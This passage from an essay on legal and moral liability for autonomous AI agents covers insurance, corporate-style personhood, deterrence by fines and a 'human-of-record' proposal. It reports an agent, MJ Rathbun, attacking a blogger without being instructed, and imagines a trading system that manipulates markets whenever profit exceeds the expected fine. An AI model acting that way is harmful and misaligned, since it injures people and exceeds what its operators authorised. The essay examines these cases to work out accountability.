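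For agents that nobody can trace to a human, Weinstock suggests treating the agent as the law treats a corporation, so that a victim would have something to sue. Industry-funded insurance pools or public compensation funds could pay the damages. In la diaria, the legal theorists Ricardo Marquisio and Serrana Delgado list corporate-style personality, compulsory insurance and manufacturer liability among the ways to turn an unclear moral responsibility into a definite legal one. They still deny that AI can be a moral agent, because they think it has nothing to lose. A company that stands for an AI would have assets to lose, but only as much as somebody had put into it. If the founders put in very little, a victim who won in court would collect almost nothing. Requiring a minimum level of insurance would prevent this.

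Even a machine that nobody can blame might respond to penalties. Huq, in *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law*, imagines a trading system that manipulates the market because the expected profit is greater than the likely penalty. If manipulation earns $g$, and a regulator catches it with probability $p$ and fines it $F$, the system will manipulate whenever

$$g > pF.$$

If manipulation brings a profit of £10 million and the fine is £40 million, a 20% chance of detection makes the expected fine only £8 million, so manipulation is profitable. At a 30% chance, the expected fine rises to £12 million and manipulation is no longer profitable. The fine would then deter the system without our having to assume that the system deserved it. But this works only if somebody has built the system to count fines as losses, and the person who did that, or neglected to, is an obvious candidate for liability.

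Sometimes nobody is liable. Huq reports an example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. In the example, an autonomous robot injures a child even though its makers took every reasonable precaution. The makers may have breached no duty, like a careful driver who hits a child running into the road. The Commission points out that the law has never provided liability for every harm, so a gap is a reason to change the law only if that gap is unacceptable.

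### Whether people blame the machine

Lawyers can treat an AI as a mere means of attribution, but the public can still blame the machine. Several commenters on Shambaugh's blog blamed the operator instead. One compared the operator's account to the excuse of someone who pulls a trigger without looking, and another compared what the operator did to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it. They chose to comment on the victim's own site, so their views are weak evidence of what most people think.

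We can blame the machine without blaming people less, just as we can fully blame a burglar and also blame the guard who left the door open. But a headline usually has room for only one culprit, and it is tempting to pick an agent that has a name, a blog and a grievance.

Delegation can also let a person cause harm without ordering it. According to its operator, MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh without being told to, and the operator's usual guidance was no more specific than "respond how you want". Shambaugh points out that someone could easily produce such an attack on purpose. A person who wanted a critic attacked could give an agent a similar personality and similarly vague replies, then truthfully say that they never ordered the attack.

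The bioethicist in Truthdig calls the resulting danger "responsibility laundering", where people shift their own responsibility onto a machine and nobody ends up responsible. Verschure similarly warns that developers and organisations could escape responsibility if we place it on a machine that cannot control its own behaviour. He compares this to punishing a soldier while ignoring the chain of command. But courts can punish a soldier and his commander for the same crime, which suggests that developers could remain fully responsible even if the machine really were responsible too.

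Truthdig proposes requiring a "human-of-record" for every agent, a publicly named person who authorises what it may do, answers for it even when it exceeds that authority, and has an absolute right to stop it. Under this rule, Shambaugh would have had someone to complain to on the first day. The rule would be harder to apply fairly at a company like OpenAI, where one employee might have to answer for 1,200 agents whose messages no human had time to read. A parliament would know to summon that employee, but the people who decided to run so many agents at once would have as much to explain.
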